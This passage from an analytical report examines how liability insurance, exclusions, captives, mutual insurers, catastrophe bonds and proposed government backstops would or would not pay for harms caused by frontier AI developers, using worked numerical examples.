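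Cover also depends on the policy year. Errors and omissions and cyber policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. General liability policies usually cover harm that happens during the year, even if the lawsuit comes later. An accident in December that leads to a lawsuit in March could therefore fall under last year's general liability policy and this year's errors and omissions policy.

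The developer's policy has no AI exclusion, but it has a sublimit of $100 million a year for losses caused by autonomous agents. The $10 million deductible counts toward the sublimit, so the insurer will pay at most $90 million a year for these losses.

Legal costs may also use up the limit. Under a standard general liability policy, the insurer usually pays defense costs on top of the limit. Under errors and omissions, cyber, and directors and officers policies, those costs usually come out of the limit, leaving less for victims. Litigation and other expenses made up about 40 percent of what insurers paid after Three Mile Island. The hospital case costs the developer's insurer $15 million to defend, which leaves $75 million.

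Finally, other claims count against the same annual limit. The insurer has already paid $30 million that year for another accident involving an agent, so it owes only $45 million for this one.

| Step | Most the insurer can pay on this judgment ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Stated limit | 200 |
| Remove the $50 million for injuries, which the policy excludes | 130 |
| Apply the $100 million sublimit for agents | 100 |
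| Subtract the $10 million deductible | 90 |
| Subtract $15 million of legal costs | 75 |
| Subtract $30 million paid on an earlier claim | 45 |

Actual cover is less than a quarter of the stated limit, and the developer's uninsured liability is $135 million unless another policy pays part of it. For a smaller accident, the size of the loss would matter more than the sublimit. With the same legal costs and earlier claim, the insurer's payment is:

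insurance payment = min(covered damages − 10, 100 − 10 − 15 − 30)

If the covered damages were $30 million, the insurer would pay $20 million.

The number of claims that the losses count as can matter more than any of these steps. In the example of the 400 firms, the court awarded $1.2 billion, an average of $3 million per firm, and the developer's policies had a $20 million retention. Insurers paid $400 million because they treated the lawsuits as one claim with one retention. If each firm's lawsuit had counted as a separate claim, and no firm's award exceeded $20 million, the insurers would have owed nothing. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies specify when several losses count as one claim.

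The insurer may also dispute whether the policy applies at all. General liability insurance covers an "occurrence", which roughly means an accident, and National Law Review warns that an insurer could argue that an injury was no accident because the company deployed its AI on purpose. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, wrote that insurers could sometimes deny directors and officers cover because of a safety issue that a company had reported internally, according to Hindustan Times. A developer that documents its models' dangerous behavior, as regulators want, also creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which might help an insurer's case.

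### OpenAI's reported $300 million

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's policies. Another unnamed source told the newspaper that the amount was much lower. The $300 million figure is still the only widely circulated dollar figure for a frontier developer's liability insurance.

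Later accounts made the $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover sound firmer than it was. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) gave it as "as much as $300 million" and noted that sources disputed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put it at about $300 million and left out the dispute. By 2026, CSIS was describing OpenAI as reportedly capped at roughly $300 million. These accounts all appear to rely on the same newspaper report, so they do not corroborate one another.

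Even if the $300 million figure for OpenAI was right, it is unclear which policies it included. "Emerging AI risks" is not a line of insurance, and brokers told the Wall Street Journal that AI companies also have the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. The $300 million could already include some of those policies, or OpenAI's total limits could be higher. Semafor described the cover as coming from Aon, but Aon is a broker, not an insurer. The public does not know which insurers sold the cover or how they divided it into layers.

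The figure is also out of date, because liability policies usually last a year and OpenAI has probably renewed or replaced the ones the newspaper's sources described. If those policies cover claims made during the policy year, a lawsuit over an accident in late 2026 would fall under a later policy, whose limit nobody has reported.

OpenAI also faces many lawsuits that might draw on the same limit, including those over suicides, a murder and two mass shootings. Suppose 20 lawsuits in one policy year each cost $5 million to defend. If legal costs count toward a $300 million limit, a third of it would be gone before any plaintiff received damages. Copyright cases could use up more, unless the policies exclude them.

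A public share offering might have revealed more. In 2026 OpenAI filed a draft registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing was confidential, so the company could begin preparing for an offering without publishing its risk disclosures, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. In September the company ruled out listing its shares that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

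### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its registration statement, published on October 26, 2026, that its insurance might be insufficient. According to National Law Review, the warning covers liability from other people's misuse of its models, the models' own behavior and their use in high-risk settings. The company called the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to buy cover for some liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". In the same passage, it said the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

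This evidence is better than the report about OpenAI in that Anthropic made the statement publicly, in a document that exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads investors. But the statement does not show how much insurance Anthropic has, because a company with $50 million of cover and one with $5 billion could both truthfully write that losses from a catastrophe might exceed their cover.

Companies also have a reason to make such warnings broad, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a loss the company had warned them about. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list took up nearly a third of a 335-page filing. Its warning is still informative, because few companies suggest that a single accident could exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. Some press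 accounts make the warning stronger than it was. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites a Wall Street Journal account that the damages could be so large that Anthropic could not obtain insurance to cover them, but Anthropic wrote only that insurers "may" lack the capacity.

Anthropic's S-1 amendment of November 2 added third-quarter results and most of the figures on contractual commitments missing from the first version, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that the amendment of November 10 gave a price range for the shares and put purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. None of these accounts gives a limit for Anthropic's liability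 insurance. American securities rules require companies to describe their material risks but do not specifically require them to publish their liability insurance limits.

Insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But copyright claims often face their own exclusions, so the settlement is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's insurers would pay if an AI agent damaged a third party's network.

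### The cover that AI companies can buy

Insurers publish some of the limits they offer. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialty AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per insured company, and Munich Re offers up to $50 million. To get $1 billion of cover at $50 million each, a developer would have to combine policies from 20 insurers, and each insurer would have to accept that the others were exposed to the same accident.

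George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage at Marsh, also said there was too little capacity, though he thought that was changing. Both companies profit when businesses buy more insurance, so both men have a reason to describe the need as urgent. The published limits for AI-specific cover support their claim, but do not show how much a developer could buy through ordinary general liability or errors and omissions policies, where insurers privately negotiate large towers of layered policies.

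Some insurers do not cover language models. Mosaic, a specialty insurer, covers some risks from software that contains AI but not from models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. The Decoder reports that insurers also worry about "nuclear verdicts", exceptionally large jury awards against young technology companies. Such verdicts make it more likely that one accident will use up a policy's whole limit.

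Most affirmative products are for businesses that use AI. According to CSIS, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask applicants structured questions about how they govern their AI, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. A mortgage lender may find this kind of product more useful than a high coverage limit, because an expert has tested the tool it relies on. But the policy may cover only the lender's own losses and not a claim by a borrower who sues over a wrongful rejection, so the lender would need to check whether it covers third parties.

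### How much of the cover is silent

Most businesses that use AI depend on "silent" cover, from policies that don't mention AI. RAND sorted insurers' responses to AI into exclusions, endorsements (changes to a standard policy), affirmative cover and silence. It drew its evidence on insurers from filings in the admitted market, where state-licensed insurers generally submit their policy forms to regulators. Large or unusual risks often go to surplus lines insurers instead, which are usually exempt from filing their forms. RAND's study is therefore better evidence about an ordinary retailer's policies than about the layers of policies a frontier AI developer buys.

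Misinformation dominated the incidents RAND examined. One form of it, false statements about a person or company, usually falls under the "personal and advertising injury" part of a general liability policy, which covers defamation. But the standard general liability form has long excluded copyright infringement outside a company's advertising. A business could therefore lack cover for intellectual property claims, the most common kind of AI lawsuit, even if its policy never mentions AI.

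The most quoted estimate is that silent cover makes up more than 90 percent of the total, but its basis is unclear. Hindustan Times attributes the figure to Aon and applies it to all AI risks that insurance covers. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, attributes it to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, and applies it to insurers' exposure to AI. The two estimates are probably not independent, because three Aon employees are among Trout's co-authors. In their summary, Trout and colleagues say only that the "vast majority" of the risk from AI agents is silent.

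This share is hard to measure directly because an insurer that never asked about AI has no record of which customers use it. It also depends on whether one measures policy limits or claims paid. Suppose a business has $15 million of ordinary liability cover that does not mention AI, and a $1 million policy that does. Silent cover makes up 94 percent of its limits. But if its most likely AI loss is a chatbot promising refunds, which only the AI policy clearly covers, silent cover might account for a small share of the claims insurers pay. It is very plausible that most cover is silent, since AI-specific policies are new and small, but the 90 percent figure should not be treated as a measurement in calculations.

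People in the industry also disagree about how reliable silent cover is. CSIS writes that ordinary business policies, mostly written before generative AI spread, are "generally agreed to cover AI". Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a Gallagher Re report, produced with MIT and Testudo, which found that standard policies give businesses only fragmented cover for AI liabilities. Both can be right, because some AI harms resemble those insurers already cover and others don't. An insurer will probably pay if a warehouse robot crushes a visitor's foot, because it would pay for the same injury from a forklift. Jaymin Kim of Marsh similarly told CNBC that AI is a technology through which familiar harms occur, not a separate category of risk. A model's gradual loss of accuracy has no familiar equivalent, so a customer claiming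 for it is more likely to face a dispute.

Silent exposure can grow even when policies don't change. Business spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, and a company that quadruples its use of AI may keep the same coverage limit. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest some underwriters are too optimistic.

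Gallagher Re's report also puts the growth in American lawsuits involving generative AI at 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, a widely repeated figure. CSIS describes it as growth in cumulative lawsuits, a total that can only rise. The comparison also starts before ChatGPT's release, when there were very few cases. The growth indicates that claims on silent cover are probably increasing, but it doesn't measure how many of those claims insurers will have to pay, or how much.

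### The standard exclusions

Many American insurers use policy forms written by Verisk's Insurance Services Office. In January 2026 the office introduced three optional forms for excluding generative AI from liability policies:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
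- CG 35 08 applies to policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her, CG 40 47 would probably remove cover for her injury, but CG 40 48 would not. If the chatbot falsely accuses a rival shop of fraud, both forms would probably remove cover for that claim. A shop might accept CG 40 48 if its chatbot only answers questions about opening hours. For a frontier developer, whose main product is generative AI, CG 40 47 could take away most of the value of a general liability policy.

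In the hospital example, the developer's errors and omissions policy excluded the $50 million for patients' injuries, but a general liability policy might pay it. If it paid in full, actual cover would rise from $45 million to $95 million. If the general liability policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion, actual cover would probably stay at $45 million.

It is less clear whether the forms apply to AI agents. *The coverage gap* says their definition of generative AI is broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. But Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for agentic AI, which suggests insurers may want clearer wording. Until a court rules, if an agent deleted a hospital's records, an insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI, and the developer could argue that the agent had acted rather than generated anything.

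Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which it introduced in several specialty lines, may apply to any claim involving the actual or alleged use, development or failure of AI, according to National Law Review. It could exclude even claims in which AI played a minor part, such as a lawsuit over advice an accountant wrote with the help of an AI summarizing tool.

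### Filed exclusions and exclusions in use

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state filings cited by Bloomberg Law. One insurance group can file the same form in many states and through several subsidiaries, so there may be far fewer insurers than filings. CSIS says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. If both counts cover roughly the same insurers, each made about 39 filings on average.

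An exclusion affects victims only if it is in the policy that would otherwise pay them. An insurer has to file the exclusion form, get any approval it needs, and then attach it to a customer's policy, usually at renewal. State regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests to exclude AI, according to CSIS's account of an April 2026 report in The Information. Many insurers may be keeping their approved forms for later use. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited.

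AIG, one of the largest American insurers, filed AI exclusions but told the Financial Times that it had "no plans to implement" them at the time. A spokesman later said that AIG automatically adopts the standard forms, which he called common practice in the industry. AIG's filings would therefore add to the count of filed exclusions without removing any cover from its customers.

Brokers are also resisting AI exclusions. Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and Marsh says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on one. Large companies can probably keep exclusions out of their policies by threatening to switch insurers, but a small firm that only one insurer will cover may have to accept them.

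An insurer may refuse to pay an AI claim even if the policy has no AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law advises policyholders to worry more, for now, about older exclusions than about AI exclusions, because insurers can also apply exclusions for data loss, professional services and contractual liability to AI claims. For example, if an accounting firm's AI tool gives a client bad advice, the firm's general liability insurer may cite a professional services exclusion and refuse to pay.

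Trout and colleagues, who support AI insurance, recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the companies that supply the underlying models, at least while those losses remain uninsurable. This would make ordinary AI cover easier to sell, but it would leave customers and their victims without cover for the failure most likely to hurt them all at once.

### What disclosure would settle

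The hospital calculation needed several facts that insurers and their customers know and the public mostly does not.

| What the calculation needs | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other American businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Up to $300 million in 2025, from unnamed sources who disagreed | Not reported | Top limits for some AI products are public |
| Line that responds | "Emerging AI risks", with no further detail | Not reported | Standard policy forms are public |
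| AI exclusions and sublimits | Not reported | Not reported | Filed forms are public, but not which customers have them |
| Deductible and treatment of legal costs | Not reported | Not reported | Usually private |
| Other claims on the same limit | Many lawsuits are public, but not what insurers have paid | Insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion settlement | Usually private |

To calculate a developer's actual cover, an outsider would need to know the insurer, line of insurance, dates, limits and deductible for each of its policies. They would also need to know of any AI exclusions or sublimits, whether legal costs count toward the limit, how the policy groups related claims, and how much of the year's limit earlier claims have used. If the developer owns one of the insurers, they would also need to know how much of the risk outside reinsurers have taken.

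Plaintiffs and business customers can already see some details of an AI company's insurance. In American federal lawsuits, a defendant generally has to show the plaintiffs any insurance agreement that might cover a judgment against it. People and businesses suing a developer may therefore know much more about its cover than investors do, but these documents usually stay between the parties. A business customer can ask a supplier for a certificate of insurance, which typically lists the policies and their limits but does not usually show how much of the limit remains or set out every exclusion.

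Developers can reasonably object to publishing everything, because plaintiffs who know that $300 million is available may demand all of it to settle, even if their case is worth less. A regulator could collect the list confidentially, as the Treasury does when it asks insurers about terrorism cover, and publish only each developer's total cover for a few standard accidents. If the hospital break-in were one of them, the regulator would publish $45 million rather than the $200 million limit.

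Trout and colleagues propose that regulators also collect market-wide figures, such as the number of AI policies in force, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. Those figures would show whether affirmative cover was replacing silent cover among the thousands of businesses that use AI. They would be much less useful for assessing a frontier developer's cover, because a market total cannot show whether one company's insurers would pay for a particular accident.

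## What pays above the insurance limit

In the hospital example, insurers paid $45 million of a $180 million judgment, which left the developer owing $135 million. A frontier developer could probably pay that in cash. If it owed $50 billion, the victims' compensation would depend on its other assets and on whether anyone else had agreed to pay. Money from outside the insurance reduces the amount of uncompensated harm, even though the developer's uninsured liability stays the same.

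### The developer's own money

Cash and securities that the developer can sell within days are the most reliable sources of payment. Data centers and chips are less reliable. The developer can sell them or borrow against them, but a company that has to sell quickly rarely gets the full price, and lenders with a claim on an asset collect from it before accident victims do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that AI startups also own a lot that is hard to sell, such as algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. Researchers can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

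Suppose a failed developer has assets worth $30 billion, of which $12 billion is collateral for loans of the same amount. It also owes $40 billion to accident victims and $20 billion to other unsecured creditors, such as suppliers. After the secured lenders collect, $18 billion is left to cover $60 billion of unsecured debt. Each unsecured creditor receives 30 percent of what it is owed, so the victims receive $12 billion.

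Market value is much less dependable than either kind of asset. It is the price investors put on the whole company, based mostly on the profits they expect in later years, and the developer can use it to pay victims only by selling new shares or borrowing. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion, with $20 billion in cash and $180 billion in expected profits, owes $100 billion after an accident. If most customers stay and the expected profits are still worth $120 billion, it can raise the missing $80 billion by selling new investors two thirds of the company. If the expected profits fall to $70 billion, investors who put in $80 billion would own a company worth at most $70 billion, so nobody would invest. The accident could easily cause such a fall, because customers might abandon the model and regulators might ban it.

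American courts generally do not make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts unless the parent guaranteed them, itself contributed to the harm or ran the subsidiary as a sham. The same rule protects individual shareholders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* counts Elon Musk's fortune, then about $374 billion, as a reason to think that his company xAI could pay a large judgment, but victims could normally collect from that fortune only if he chose to put the money into the company.

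### Self-insurance and captives

A company self-insures when it plans to pay any losses itself, perhaps from a reserve. CSIS reports that Anthropic has considered using investors' money to pay future settlements. A captive is a more formal arrangement in which the company pays premiums to an insurer it owns. This avoids an outside insurer's markup, requires less disclosure and gives the company direct access to reinsurers.

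Suppose a developer's captive insurer issues the developer a $1 billion policy. The captive holds $200 million, reinsurers have agreed to pay another $500 million, and the last $300 million would have to come from the developer after the accident. Only the reinsurers' $500 million adds to what the developer could have paid without the policy. The captive's $200 million came from the developer, though moving it to the captive can still help victims if a regulator stops the developer from taking it back. If the captive has lent the money back to the developer, victims gain almost nothing from the transfer.

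In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout objects to captives mainly because of their incentives. An ordinary insurer with a poor credit rating loses customers, but a captive's only customer is its owner. A captive is therefore unlikely to refuse cover or raise the price when its owner takes too many risks.

### How limited assets affect care

Shavell argued in 1986 that people who can't pay in full for the harm they might cause have too little incentive to prevent it. The same applies to companies. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that causes $100 billion in damages. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by just $50 million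 a year, and the developer wouldn't buy it.

Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer can see the safeguard and charge less for it. With $60 billion of cover at a fair price, the safeguard would cut the premium by $300 million, and the developer would buy it. With $20 billion of cover, which Trout takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers can provide to one company, the total saving would be only $150 million. The safeguard pays for itself only once the cover reaches $50 billion.

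However, a company facing bankruptcy pays for safety partly with money that would otherwise go to victims. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed that this makes safety cheaper for the owners and could even lead them to spend too much on it. This effect is small for rare disasters. In the example, it lowers the expected cost of the $300 million safeguard by about $1.5 million. Trout finds strong evidence for Shavell's basic effect in studies of environmental accidents, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling. Boomhower's study also found that compulsory insurance can help.

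Shavell's model leaves out the profits that owners lose if their company closes or its creditors take it over. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added them in a 2017 model, which Trout discusses. If the developer's future profits are worth $90 billion to its owners, an accident that bankrupts it costs them $100 billion, and the safeguard is worth $500 million a year to them, the same as its value to society. If those profits are worth $200 billion, the owners would pay up to $1.05 billion a year for the same safeguard, more than twice its value to society.

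The wish to survive can also reduce care. Suppose a different safeguard costs only $30 million and also halves the chance of an accident, but delays new models and so adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that the developer goes out of business. The company in Shavell's model would buy it, since it saves $50 million. Owners with $100 billion at stake would refuse, because they would gain $500 million from fewer accidents but lose $1 billion from the higher chance of commercial failure. Whether the survival motive helps therefore depends on which danger is greater. Trout thinks that for AI startups it is the danger of falling behind, because they lose money quickly and need investors to keep believing in their growth. Consistent with this, studies of other industries find that companies with low operating margins tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work.

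The model assumes that profits cluster around one likely outcome. Evans and Gilpatric accept that this may not hold for a company launching a major new product, because the product might succeed spectacularly or fail completely. Frontier developers fit that description well, and companies in this position do not always take more care when they have more assets.

Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps when a company is in financial distress, and would rather require the company to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout replies that this rule would increase the distress by giving the company another way to be shut down. He also argues that premiums make the company pay part of the cost of a future accident now, and that insurers can require safety measures or refuse cover. Trout is right about how the asset rule affects incentives, but the rule would at least leave something for victims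 to collect.

### Are frontier developers judgment-proof?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* used developers' finances up to mid-2025 to examine whether they could pay an unexpected $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions, so Trout thought they were extremely unlikely to fail. He thought smaller companies such as Mistral, Cohere and Anthropic probably would, though he considered Anthropic the most likely of them to raise more money. OpenAI was harder to judge because it had lost about $5 billion in 2024 and, although investors valued it at $300 billion, nobody knew whether they would put in more after a disaster or try to get out.

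That assessment is out of date for Anthropic. Investors valued the company at about $60 billion then, but its November 2026 share offering alone raised more than $100 billion. It could now pay $20 billion. However, it must pay $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027. If its revenue covered only its other costs, those payments would leave about $29 billion of $100 billion from the offering.

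If Anthropic failed, its suppliers could claim for broken contracts alongside accident victims, although the suppliers could reduce their losses by selling the computing power to someone else. If Anthropic had $29 billion left, owed victims $100 billion and owed suppliers a tenth of its commitments to them, the victims would receive about $15 billion, assuming no secured lenders had to be paid first. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for it.

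Trout chose $20 billion as an amount insurers might conceivably cover, not as an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. He and his co-authors later described a scenario with $100 billion in direct damages, which any company without a very profitable older business would find much harder to pay.

Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main reason developers take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, since both men believe they are in a race of enormous importance. He may well be right, but the $80 billion would still matter a great deal to the victims of an accident.

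### Money from outside the company

Five proposals would bring in money from beyond the developer that caused the accident.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays | Effect on the developer's actual cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | A covered claim against a member | Members, through premiums, and any reinsurers | Rises by the policy limit, if the mutual has the money |
| Catastrophe bond | An event or loss that the bond defines | Investors, who receive yearly payments beforehand | Rises by the amount of the bond, if the trigger fits the liability |
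| Shared residual liability | A developer cannot pay a judgment | Rival developers, after the accident | None, but victims receive more |
| Federal backstop | A catastrophe that an official certifies | Taxpayers, above private and industry layers | Rises if the money reaches the developer's insurers |
| Government insurance | A disaster too large for private insurers | Taxpayers, with fees from developers | Rises by whatever the government promises to pay |

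### A developers' mutual

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that a few frontier developers each carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and expects cover much beyond $500 million to be unavailable. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer that they own together. If they could not agree, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

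At a premium rate of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year. Five developers would together pay $1 billion a year, so even without claims or expenses the mutual would need two years to collect enough for one full claim. Until then it would rely on reinsurance or extra capital from its members. If a flaw shared by their models led to full claims against all five, the mutual would need $10 billion.

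That is the main objection to a mutual with so few members. The members also compete fiercely and may not trust one another with details of their models. Trout answers that owners who share losses have good reason to police each other and to fund safety research together. He points to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that requires its members to belong to the industry's inspection institute and bases premiums partly on the inspections. But it mainly insures the owners' plants and lost output, not harm to the public, so the comparison is indirect.

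Reactor owners had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better. This is weak evidence, because the mutual started after the accident, when regulators and operators had also become stricter.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money before the disaster, and a company set up for the purpose keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If the defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes toward the damages and the investors lose it. Because the money is already set aside, paying victims does not depend on anyone still being solvent, which is an advantage over a mutual that has yet to build up its funds.

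Reti and Weil, writing for AI Frontiers, assume that investors in an AI bond would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they expect investors to demand an extra return of four to six times that loss:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same prices, $20 billion of bonds would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, so bonds are an expensive way to cover the largest losses.

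What triggers payment matters as much as the amount. A court judgment is accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment, but the developer might owe billions for an accident that doesn't meet the definition and so triggers no payment. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. This avoids disputes over responsibility, but a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with everyone else. To restore the incentive to be careful, Reti and Weil would raise or lower each developer's coupon according to an independent index of its safety.

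Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes. An AI catastrophe probably would coincide with a fall in AI shares, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds could lose money on both the bonds and their shares. Reti and Weil reply that investors can protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but that protection costs money, so investors would want a higher coupon. They also argue that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. A failed sale could equally mean that investors did not understand the trigger.

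### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay in full, the other frontier developers be required to pay the rest. American states have a similar arrangement for insurers that fail. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

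Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and can pay $30 billion from its insurance and assets. If its four rivals have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the remaining risk, they cover the $70 billion shortfall by paying $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion. Victims are paid in full if all four can afford it, which is doubtful just after an AI catastrophe. Victims also get nothing from the scheme if courts do not hold the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

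Developers might be less careful if rivals share the bill. Friedman would address this mainly by making rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money, so that its whole net worth works like a deductible. He accepts that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or deliver its technology to someone worse, and suggests exceptions or a fixed monetary threshold. In those cases, rivals' payments could be loans the company must repay. He also argues that the public already bears the losses from such carelessness, and that rivals who bore them instead would have reason to monitor one another.

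The nuclear industry gives some reason for doubt. American reactor owners have had to share the cost of one another's worst accidents since 1975, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that they did not form a mutual insurer or regulate themselves effectively until after Three Mile Island. Friedman's formula could also weaken the incentive to be careful, because computing power and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, so a large developer with excellent safeguards might owe more than a small reckless one.

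### A staged federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered backstop modeled on nuclear insurance, in which the government would pay only after private insurers and an industry pool had paid their shares. CSIS takes its figures from Trout and his co-authors, who suggest about $500 million in private insurance and a pool in the low tens of billions. With $500 million in private insurance and a $20 billion pool, a $60 billion judgment would cost the government $39.5 billion.

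CSIS wants the backstop to come last, after a national database of AI incidents and a map of what insurers exclude, because without these Congress could not tell how large the backstop should be or whether it was needed. The drawback is that no backstop would be in place if a catastrophe happened first.

Congress would also have to specify precisely what kind of model failure would be the trigger, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. As a warning about unclear terms, CSIS cites a dispute of about $1.4 billion over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The parties did not settle until January 2024.

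The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a free guarantee has a cost to the government even in years when nobody uses it. If the $60 billion judgment had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the government would be giving away cover worth about $40 million a year.

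A more serious objection is that developers will take less care if the public bears the largest losses. CSIS answers that the private and industry layers keep developers' money at risk. Whether that is enough depends on how the pool divides losses among developers. The developer in the earlier example has $10 billion in assets and a $300 million safeguard against a $100 billion accident. Without a backstop, the safeguard saves it $50 million a year. If the government pays everything above $20.5 billion and five developers share the $20 billion pool equally, the safeguard saves this developer about $2.5 million in premiums and $20 million in payments to the pool. That is less than half of what it saved before, because the backstop also protects the developer's assets. Charging riskier developers more could reverse this.

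Refusing to create a backstop would not remove the problem entirely. Trout points out that governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue an important industry or help disaster victims, so developers may expect free public help anyway. How much they would get is uncertain. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but such help appears to have been quite limited. A public backlash could also make a rescue less likely.

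### A government fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge developers for the risk in advance. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were in regular surveys. If the experts thought a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

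Developers would be tempted to understate the risk, so the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30 percent of experts choose an answer that the group expected only 20 percent to choose, those who chose it earn a bonus. Under the right conditions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Trout would also survey mostly independent experts, and could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

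The method rewards honesty, but experts can be honest and still all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Trout replies that a survey would use more private information than a court or a government inspector could, and that developers could report what their secrets imply about risk without revealing them. The survey would be more precise than the old federal reactor fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power and gave its owner no reward for running it more safely. A fee based on computing power could also fail to reward safety unless the survey gave developers credit for their safeguards.

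Trout would spend the fees on AI programs in the public interest, especially safety research. He would also use them to match developers' own contributions, favoring projects with several backers. Under the standard matching formula, a project with one $9 million contribution would receive no extra money, while one with three $3 million contributions would receive another $18 million. The spending might prevent some disasters, but money spent on research can't compensate victims, so taxpayers would have to. Trout recommends an expiration date, or terms that shift more of the risk to private companies as they become able to bear it. He accepts that the government could not pay for a disaster that threatened human survival either, and that the fee would then be only a tax on creating the risk.

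## Estimates of the gap for frontier developers

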